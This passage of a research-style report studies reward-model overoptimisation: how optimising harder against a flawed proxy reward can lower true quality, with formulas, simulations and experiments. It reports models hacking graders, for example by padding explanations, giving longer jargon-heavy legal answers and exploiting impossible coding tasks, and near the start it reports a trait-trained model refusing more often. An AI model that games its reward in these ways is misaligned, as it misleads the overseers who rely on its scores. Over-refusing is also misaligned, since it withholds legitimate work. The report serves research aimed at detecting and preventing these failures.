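A control run provides the most direct evidence that the content of the reward matters. The researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had improved results on seven.

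The trait-trained model also refused more often than the standard model: 23.9% of the time compared with 13.2% on the alignment evaluations, and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the extra refusals do not explain its gains. Where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, but its advantage almost disappeared on the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning.

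The results on reward hacking also vary by test. The model trained on all twelve domains did better on two outside benchmarks, but on impossible coding tasks the two models misbehaved at similar rates, 49.7% and 47.3%. On the sixteen evaluations that used data from real users, the twelve-domain model's average advantage was 3.6 points, well below its overall advantage.

The improvement was fairly robust to hostile instructions. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the standard model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Jagadeesh and colleagues also report that trait scores rose across successive OpenAI models between April 2025 and April 2026, which does not fit a simple rule that more advanced training makes behaviour worse.

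However, the main experiment held compute constant and changed the reward, so it does not show that a good reward stays good under much more training. The trait scores are also proxies, and longer training might produce answers that meet the criteria for honesty without being honest. To settle this, developers would have to run many times more reinforcement learning on the same trait rewards and check whether scores on the independent evaluations kept improving.

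## When selecting harder on a flawed measure lowers true value

Whether a reward remains a good guide under much stronger optimisation depends on where its errors fall and how large the rare ones are. In one small best-of-n example, increasing n always helps even though almost every score is wrong. A second example has only one wrong score in 10,000, but increasing n eventually eliminates the whole gain.

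### A noisy proxy

Suppose each output has a true value X, and the proxy scores it as X + Z, where Z is the proxy's error. X and Z each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are independent, meaning that an output's true value gives no information about its error.

How much true value should a developer expect from an output with score s? X and Z have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so their expected values given s must be equal. They must also add up to s. Therefore:

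E[X | X + Z = s] = s/2

On average, an output that scores 4 gets 2 points from quality (X) and 2 from luck (Z). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a more general version, in which the fraction of the score due to quality is the variance of X divided by the combined variance of X and Z.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2. If m is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected score is √2 × m. Half of that, m/√2, is true value, which comes to 1.25 for the best of 16, 2.29 for the best of 1,000 and 3.03 for the best of 60,000. The gains slow down, but expected true value keeps rising with n, even though it falls short of the score, because the expected winning score keeps rising and half of it is always true value.

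Gao and colleagues conclude that if this kind of noise were the only problem, the true reward would always rise with the proxy reward. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so there must have been another problem.

### A proxy with a rare flaw

Now suppose the score equals the true value, except that one output in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the grader. These flawed outputs outscore all the others, but their true value averages 0, the same as that of an output picked at random. With probability 0.9999ⁿ, none of the n draws is flawed and the highest-scoring output is the best of them. Otherwise a flawed output wins and the expected gain is zero. The overall expected gain is therefore m × 0.9999ⁿ.

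| Answers drawn (n) | Gain with the noisy proxy | Chance that a flawed output is present | Gain with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.16% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 60,000 | 3.03 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

The gain in true value peaks at about 900 answers per prompt and then falls sharply. A developer who drew 16 answers per prompt would encounter the flaw about once in 600 prompts, so they would reasonably expect drawing more answers to help.

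An ordinary accuracy test would also favour the wrong proxy, because the noisy one puts 75% of random pairs in the right order and the one with the rare flaw puts 99.99% in the right order. In this example, flawed outputs are no worse than average, so the collapse only returns the developer to the starting point. If flawed outputs were worth −3 each, picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs would still gain about 2.65 on average, but picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 would average almost −3.

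Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four patterns the true reward can follow as n grows: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. They state that it never changes direction more than once. This is true if the average true value changes direction at most once from the lowest-scoring outputs to the highest, but not for every proxy. Suppose one output in 1,000 gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the proxy but has a true value of 0, while one in ten million has a true value of 10 and scores even higher. The expected gain is then about 1.7 for the best of 16 outputs, 0.1 for the best of 100,000 and 10 for the best of 100 million.

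### Thin and thick tails

Whether an error behaves like the noise or like the flaw depends a lot on the tail of its distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. With a bell curve, an error above 4 standard deviations occurs about once in 32,000 draws, and one above 8 about once in 1.6 quadrillion. With a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, an error twice as large is only eight times as rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does with a power law.

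In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. They prove theorems about what happens when they keep only the outputs that score above a cut-off and then raise the cut-off. Maier and colleagues base their warning about strong optimisation on these theorems.

| True value | Error | Average true value of the outputs kept, as the cut-off rises |
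|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all outputs |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Eventually falls |

To pass a cut-off of c, an output with true value x needs an error of at least c − x. With exponential errors, raising the cut-off reduces every output's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of outputs that pass stays the same. If the errors average 0.1 and true values run from 0 to 1, the average true value of the outputs that pass levels off at 0.90.

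When errors follow a power law, true value has almost no effect on which outputs pass a very high cut-off, because an error of 10 is only slightly rarer than one of 9.5. If the chance that an error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^2.5, outputs that score above 2 have an average true value of 0.64, while those that score above 11 average 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from choosing at random.

For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a developer should be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Yet the noisy proxy is safe at any level of selection with a correlation of just 0.71, so a developer also needs to know the error's tail to judge how much selection is safe. In one of their cases, where both the goal and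 the error follow power laws, the harm appears only when the developer keeps about one output in 4 million.

In all these cases, the damage is limited because the measure's error is independent of true value. An output with a higher true value needs a smaller error in its favour to reach any given score, so selection can never favour worse outputs over better ones. The average true value may rise and fall as selection gets harder, but it cannot end up below the average before selection.

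The theorems describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict, but real searches stop well before that. If the rare flaw added a fixed bonus of 20 points, its error would have an upper limit and no heavy tail, yet the gain would still collapse between 1,000 and 60,000 answers. The errors that matter to a developer are the ones the search can reach.

### What a KL limit does and does not guarantee

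Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting the KL divergence does not guarantee a good outcome if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Under any limit, however small, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward.

The construction makes a policy produce huge errors slightly more often. Raising the probability of an output from P to α adds roughly α × ln(α/P) nats of KL divergence from the original policy. Suppose an error above t has probability 1/t³, and the new policy raises that probability to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward. When t is 1,000, the policy makes such errors 1% of the time and the divergence is about 0.16 nats. When t is a million, it makes them once in 100,000 outputs and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If errors followed a bell curve, the divergence would grow with t, because the probability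 of a huge error would shrink so fast.

If the true reward has thin tails under the starting policy, any policy that stays close to it in KL divergence must have nearly the same average true reward. A tight KL limit therefore prevents both a large drop and a large improvement in true reward, though the proxy reward may still rise sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, even though the true reward ends up about where it started. An earlier forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains the name by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability at an old task but does not become much worse than random at it.

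The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow, which might let the true reward grow too. They also proved that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have tails as thin as a bell curve's, and the true reward has thin tails and no upper limit, then the true reward rises without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

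Divergence in nats is a poor safety standard because policies with the same divergence can produce the rare flaw at very different rates. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.8 nats and picks a flawed output 0.16% of the time. A policy with the same divergence, but changed only to make the flaw more likely, could produce flawed outputs 26% of the time. Reinforcement learning could move towards such a policy once it had come across the flaw, if flawed outputs received a high enough reward.

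Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, since no output can then earn an enormous score. A cap makes less difference to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. It can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward didn't reflect them.

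### When errors depend on true value

The reassuring results assume that the error is independent of the true value. This assumption may fail because graders tend to make their largest mistakes on particular kinds of output, and those outputs may be bad.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies questions that have right and wrong answers. The scores of the right answers follow one bell curve and those of the wrong answers follow another. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The averages of the two curves matter most when n is small, and their spreads matter most when n is large. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises and then falls towards zero as n grows, even though neither curve has a heavy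 tail.

The wrong answers catch up at roughly this number of draws:

n = exp(gap² / (2 × d²))

Here the gap is the difference between the two average scores, and d is the difference between the two standard deviations. If the gap is 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes at about 270,000 draws when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, about 260 draws when it is 1.3, and about 7 when it is 1.5. A modest difference in spread, which a developer could easily overlook, therefore determines whether the problem appears after a few draws or only after hundreds of thousands. The formula gives a rough scale, not the exact peak, but Yano and colleagues report that scores from real reward models fit the predicted patterns.

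Requiring errors to average zero at every level of quality doesn't help much. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but adds bell-shaped noise to middling ones. If the noise is wide enough, the highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have thicker tails for worse outputs. As selection becomes stricter, it increasingly favours these worse outputs, and the average true value falls without limit.

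El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a more familiar kind of dependence, in which a recommendation algorithm shows content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The developers' test gives the user's original taste ten times as much weight as it really has, so it underestimates the drift. Across the candidate algorithms, the test score and the true satisfaction score had a correlation of 0.8. Of 100,000 candidates, the best had a true score of 56,539, but the one that did best on the test had a true score of only 986. They caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

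### How reinforcement learning can turn a corner

Best-of-n picks from a fixed supply of outputs, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step. Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain how the true reward can fall during reinforcement learning. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, they treat each policy as a point in space. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction that increases it fastest.

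Inside the shape, training can move the policy directly along the proxy's arrow. If the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction and has to slide along the face, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot divides its day between cooking, cleaning and standing idle. Its owner values a full day of cleaning at 2 points and a full day of cooking at 1, but the proxy swaps these values. The angle between the arrows is 37 degrees.

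| Stage | Share of day cooking | Share of day cleaning | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No idle time left | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Proxy reward at its maximum | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In a realistic problem, the region of possible behaviour has many faces, and the optimisation path bends each time it meets a new one. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases along this path. The path therefore aligns less and less with the direction of the proxy reward, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as training continues. This is one of the few precise arguments that optimisation pressure itself adds to the risk.

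Karwowski and colleagues saw such a fall in true reward in 19.3% of their simulated cases, but this figure is not an estimate of how often language models would show the same pattern. It depends on how they made their proxies, which was to mix the true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to distant rewards. The number of situations in the world made no clear difference. Most falls were small. In follow-up runs on random worlds, the average fall, including cases with no fall, was about 0.03 or less on a scale where 0 is the worst possible policy and 1 is the best.

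The stopping rule follows from the geometry. A developer who knows that the angle between the rewards is at most θ should stop training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the robot example, that threshold is 1.34. The robot gains 2.24 proxy reward per unit of distance while it has idle time and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak.

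The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every simulated case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward, depending on the type of world. It loses reward because it has to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle θ, including those that would have kept rising. The losses were uneven, and in randomly generated worlds the same experiments by Karwowski and colleagues show a median loss close to zero. A developer also needs a reliable upper limit on θ, since the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

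Shang and colleagues point out that even a policy that never turns such a corner may stall near a bad output that the proxy scores above the starting average but below the best output.

### Which assumptions real reward models meet

The evidence on the tails of reward scores is mildly encouraging. Kwa and colleagues had a chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

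However, these tests could easily miss a rare flaw. A sample of 16,000 texts has a one-in-five chance of missing a flaw that affects one output in 10,000, and would almost certainly miss one that affects one in a million. Thin-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are thin-tailed.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is much harder to defend. If errors in reward models were thin-tailed and independent of quality, overoptimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike, although they acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Gao and colleagues attribute overoptimisation mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For instance, if a reward model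 gives longer answers higher scores, its biggest errors occur on answers that are far too long, so the errors depend directly on what is wrong with the output.

A pass/fail grader's scores have no tail, because every passing output gets the same mark, but its errors depend entirely on quality, since only a wrong output can pass wrongly. If the developer picks at random among the outputs that pass, sampling more outputs cannot make the result worse on average. The share of passing outputs that are exploits depends on how common exploits are compared with honest solutions. If a model solves a task honestly once in 100 attempts and finds an exploit once in 10,000, about 1% of passing outputs are exploits. If the task is so hard that honest solutions appear only once in a million attempts, the same exploit accounts for about 99% of them.

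## What the measured overoptimisation curves show

The theorems do not show whether the true reward peaks and then declines with real reward models, or how much optimisation it takes to reach the peak. Finding out requires measuring the true reward repeatedly as optimisation increases, which for most tasks means paying people to judge thousands of answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this cost by using a second reward model in place of people. Many later studies use the same method, so its weaknesses affect much of the evidence.

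### A reward model in place of people

OpenAI already had a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which it had built for its InstructGPT models. Gao and colleagues treated this model's score as the truth and called it the gold reward. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.

2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. They collected 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth of them for testing.

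3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000 comparisons. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

The researchers trained the proxy reward models on labels from the gold model, which took the place of human labellers. They shifted and scaled the scores so that the starting policy's average score was 0 and the gold rewards had a standard deviation of 1. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and the main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

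With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising.

### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that if true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a given divergence can gain at most √(2 × KL), or about 1.41 × d, however good its reward model. The best possible result is therefore a straight line on this scale, which helps to explain why the scale works. With an imperfect proxy, the gold reward starts along a shallower line and then bends downwards.

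These formulas fitted the gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and β sets how sharply the curve bends. The slope at distance d is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

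For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 nat | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 nats | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 nats | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 nats | 4 | 0 |

Someone who draws 22,000 answers does no better than someone who draws six, although the proxy reward is much higher.

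For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β − β log d, so the reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the divergence, d², is 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55 nats.

Extra compute moves a policy along these curves much faster in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If that continued, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose its entire gain. In the best-of-n example, it would take about 160,000 times as many answers as the best choice of n to lose the entire gain. Both multiples are extrapolated from the formulas, and the best-of-n measurements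 stopped at about 10 nats. Still, they suggest that training too long is a bigger concern than drawing too many answers.

A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many sets of points, so predicting new points is a better test. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the results accurately. This was a demanding test because most of the decline in the worked example comes after n = 1,000, with the gold reward falling from 1.00 at its peak to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000.

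The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers tried several formulas and kept the one that extrapolated best from low divergence to high, so the extrapolation did not test a prediction made in advance. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which eventually rose roughly linearly with d, but their fits underestimated it at high divergence. A developer who sees only the proxy reward therefore cannot use these formulas to work out how far the true reward has fallen behind.

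Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward peaked, because β fell smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit came from the lower β. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.33 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 55. More training comparisons also helped. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

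### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the higher an answer's reward, the more the ideal policy raises its probability, so the change in an answer's probability implies a reward for it. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards agree with the comparisons. The original form of DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy never searches for answers that a separate grader overrates, so one might expect overoptimisation to disappear.

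*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that overoptimisation persisted with DPO and two related methods. The researchers used each method, at seven strengths of KL control, to train open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As the models moved further from the starting model, their win rate rose and then fell. Under looser KL control, the best result often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

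Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic curve in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiments therefore suggest that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that the comparisons never cover. In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers, and one rater prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. A policy that always gives the unrated answer, C, does as well on the training objective as one that gives A and B equally often. The models also learned to exploit answer length, among other things, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

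### Newer models and stricter tests

For open-ended questions, developers now often use a language model to mark each answer against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the answers against the same rubrics.

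With the weak grader, the proxy reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark not used in training, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint. It might have peaked later in a longer run, but over this range the choice of grader determined whether more training raised or lowered the score.

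*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar curve on questions unlike those in training. On a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On a science test, the gold score fell by 22 percentage points from its peak.

All these experiments rely on one model to check another. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action by an AI agent, based on ten features such as the tool in use and the user's role. The policy must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can check which features matter in each case. The true reward is high when the explanation cites all the features that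 matter and no others.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against the exact reward and against several flawed checkers. The true reward was 0.731 at the start.

| What the checker rewards | Proxy reward at the end | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The exact true reward | Same as true reward | 0.871 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
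| Citing the features that matter, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Citing enough features to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |

The last two checkers cannot detect padding, and the policy learned to pad. In one case it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Nearly every answer already passed the checker that looked only at the decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from.

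Some flaws did little harm. One checker could not distinguish certain related features but still ranked most explanations correctly, and training against it raised the true reward to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another. The errors that caused a decline rewarded something the policy could easily do more of. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the worst checker again in ten more training runs, with different models and settings. It gave a worse result than the exact reward in all ten, by more than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the loss varied too much to yield a general formula.

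*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on legal questions with known answers fell sharply. On 320 held-out examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

### Do larger policies overoptimise more?

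Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, first against a small proxy and then against a large one. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, since it started from a higher gold reward. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same size. The researchers had expected the larger policy to peak sooner, as it should if more capable policies are better at finding a grader's errors.

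This brief test covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues say that testing more might reveal a trend. Later researchers sometimes relied on the result without checking it. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to help justify the choice of policy.

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model overoptimised most. The 1-billion-parameter model's performance began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. However, the rewards were implied by the policy's own probabilities rather than given by a separate reward model, so a larger policy also meant a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimisation, which could explain the whole effect.

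The closest later test supports the original finding. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-grader experiment on medical questions with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At both of these sizes and the original one, the panel initially rejected about 39% of newly credited criteria, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, with a language model choosing the better of two drafts. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. When the judge was a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned in writing before choosing, gold scores for the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of about 460 training steps. Scores for the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked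 around step 320, and those for the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

Gao and colleagues had expected this pattern, but the two results do not directly conflict. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence, and a large policy may have moved further in each step. The 8-billion-parameter policy also reached the highest peak. When a judge of the same size gave its verdict without written reasoning, that policy kept improving until about step 450, so the early peak depended on the combination of policy and judge.

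The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced policies with lower peaks. This casts doubt on Gao and colleagues' tentative suggestion that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation.

Together, the experiments do not show that larger policies generally overoptimise a fixed grader more. But they also give little reason to assume that size never matters, because no policy had more than 32 billion parameters and the one clear exception involved a judge that looked better than its rival in ordinary tests.

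### What a gold model can miss

An example in Gao and colleagues' paper shows a gold model's limitations. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of how potholes let in water, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored the second answer higher, though most readers would say that only the first is right.

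Such errors matter more if the proxy shares them. The proxies learned from the gold model's judgements and had the same basic design, so an answer that exploited a weakness in both would count as a real gain, and the curves would understate overoptimisation. The curves also omit any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

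Language models can be more lenient than human experts when they mark mathematics answers. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected answers that had passed an automatic check and asked human experts to mark them again. The experts rejected 28% of the answers on problems where the model had needed two attempts to get one pass and one fail, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Harder problems need more attempts, so these figures do not isolate the effect of searching longer. Two language models that marked the same kinds of answers rejected far fewer, with rates of 24% and 13% in the group that had needed five to eight attempts.

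Even a strong panel of models can only measure the criteria in its instructions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise. Whether the same run counts as progress or decline therefore depends on which reference stands in for the true reward.

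Raychev and colleagues found something similar in fiction. In one of their successful runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line, and the gold model still rated them highly. When they used another language model to compare the output of their two kinds of judge, the advantage seen in the gold model's scores almost disappeared, with 42 wins out of 80.

Direct evidence from people is scarcer, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports human evaluations of a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. People rated the policy as improved after 79 steps and much worse after 158, while the proxy reward rose throughout. These two checkpoints show that the true reward fell, but they are too few to test a formula for the curve.

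*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward at first follows A√KL + B × KL if a policy reweights outputs in the ideal way for a KL penalty. This is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. On human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, including the second term reduced the average prediction error by between 6% and 34%. The main tests covered only very light optimisation, stopping at 0.10 nats, while even best-of-2 reaches 0.19. A negative B means that gains are starting to slow, but it does not imply that they will later reverse.

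### Where the formulas stop working

KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing optimisation methods, though it is useful within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to overoptimise. Changes of wording that affect neither reward still increase the divergence. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In a small DPO experiment by Choi and colleagues, scored by a second reward model, training achieved only about half the gain of ideal reweighting at the same divergence.

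Researchers may be recording different quantities as the divergence. *Better Call Reward* reports a divergence of about 0.007 nats at step 45, by which point accuracy on 84 held-out examples had fallen from 50% to 33% in 30 steps. If that divergence were measured over whole answers, accuracy could have moved at most about 6 percentage points from its starting level. The figure is probably an average per token or some other measure, so we can't use it to tell whether this model peaked earlier than those of Gao and colleagues.

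Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula also fails close to the starting policy. Its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it gives a gain above the theoretical limit of 1.41 × d whenever the divergence is below about 0.19 nats. The formula describes the middle and later parts of training, so developers cannot rely on it to predict the effect of the first few steps.

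*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* says that studies with such different tasks and measures can support common mechanisms but not a universal law. The evidence fits that reading, since a rise and fall has appeared with learned reward models, rubric graders, direct training on comparisons and human judges, while some good graders produced no decline in the range tested. The values of α and β are specific to a grader, task and method, and nobody has shown how to apply them to a different combination.

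The curves come from policies that found a grader's mistakes by trial and error. Gao and colleagues did not think the models of 2022 were powerful enough to manipulate a grader deliberately. They warned that the scaling laws might break down once models could, possibly through an abrupt change that no one could predict from the earlier trend.

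## How much of the growth in compute becomes pressure on a proxy

The overoptimisation curves use a scale of KL divergence, whereas forecasts of AI development use the number of operations. To connect the two, we need to estimate how fast training compute is growing, how much of it goes into reinforcement learning, and how far a given amount of reinforcement learning moves a policy. Outsiders know the growth rate fairly well but have a poor idea of the share that goes into reinforcement learning. How far the policy moves depends so much on the method that ten times the compute might add 2 nats of KL divergence or multiply the divergence by 100.

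### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen about 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

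Developers achieved this growth by running more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer, and each of these has limits. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. The largest training runs can grow faster than that only while their developers take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which growth in their compute would depend more directly on total chip production.

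Training runs may stop getting longer around 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers will reach that length around then if training time keeps growing 1.4 times a year. Training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

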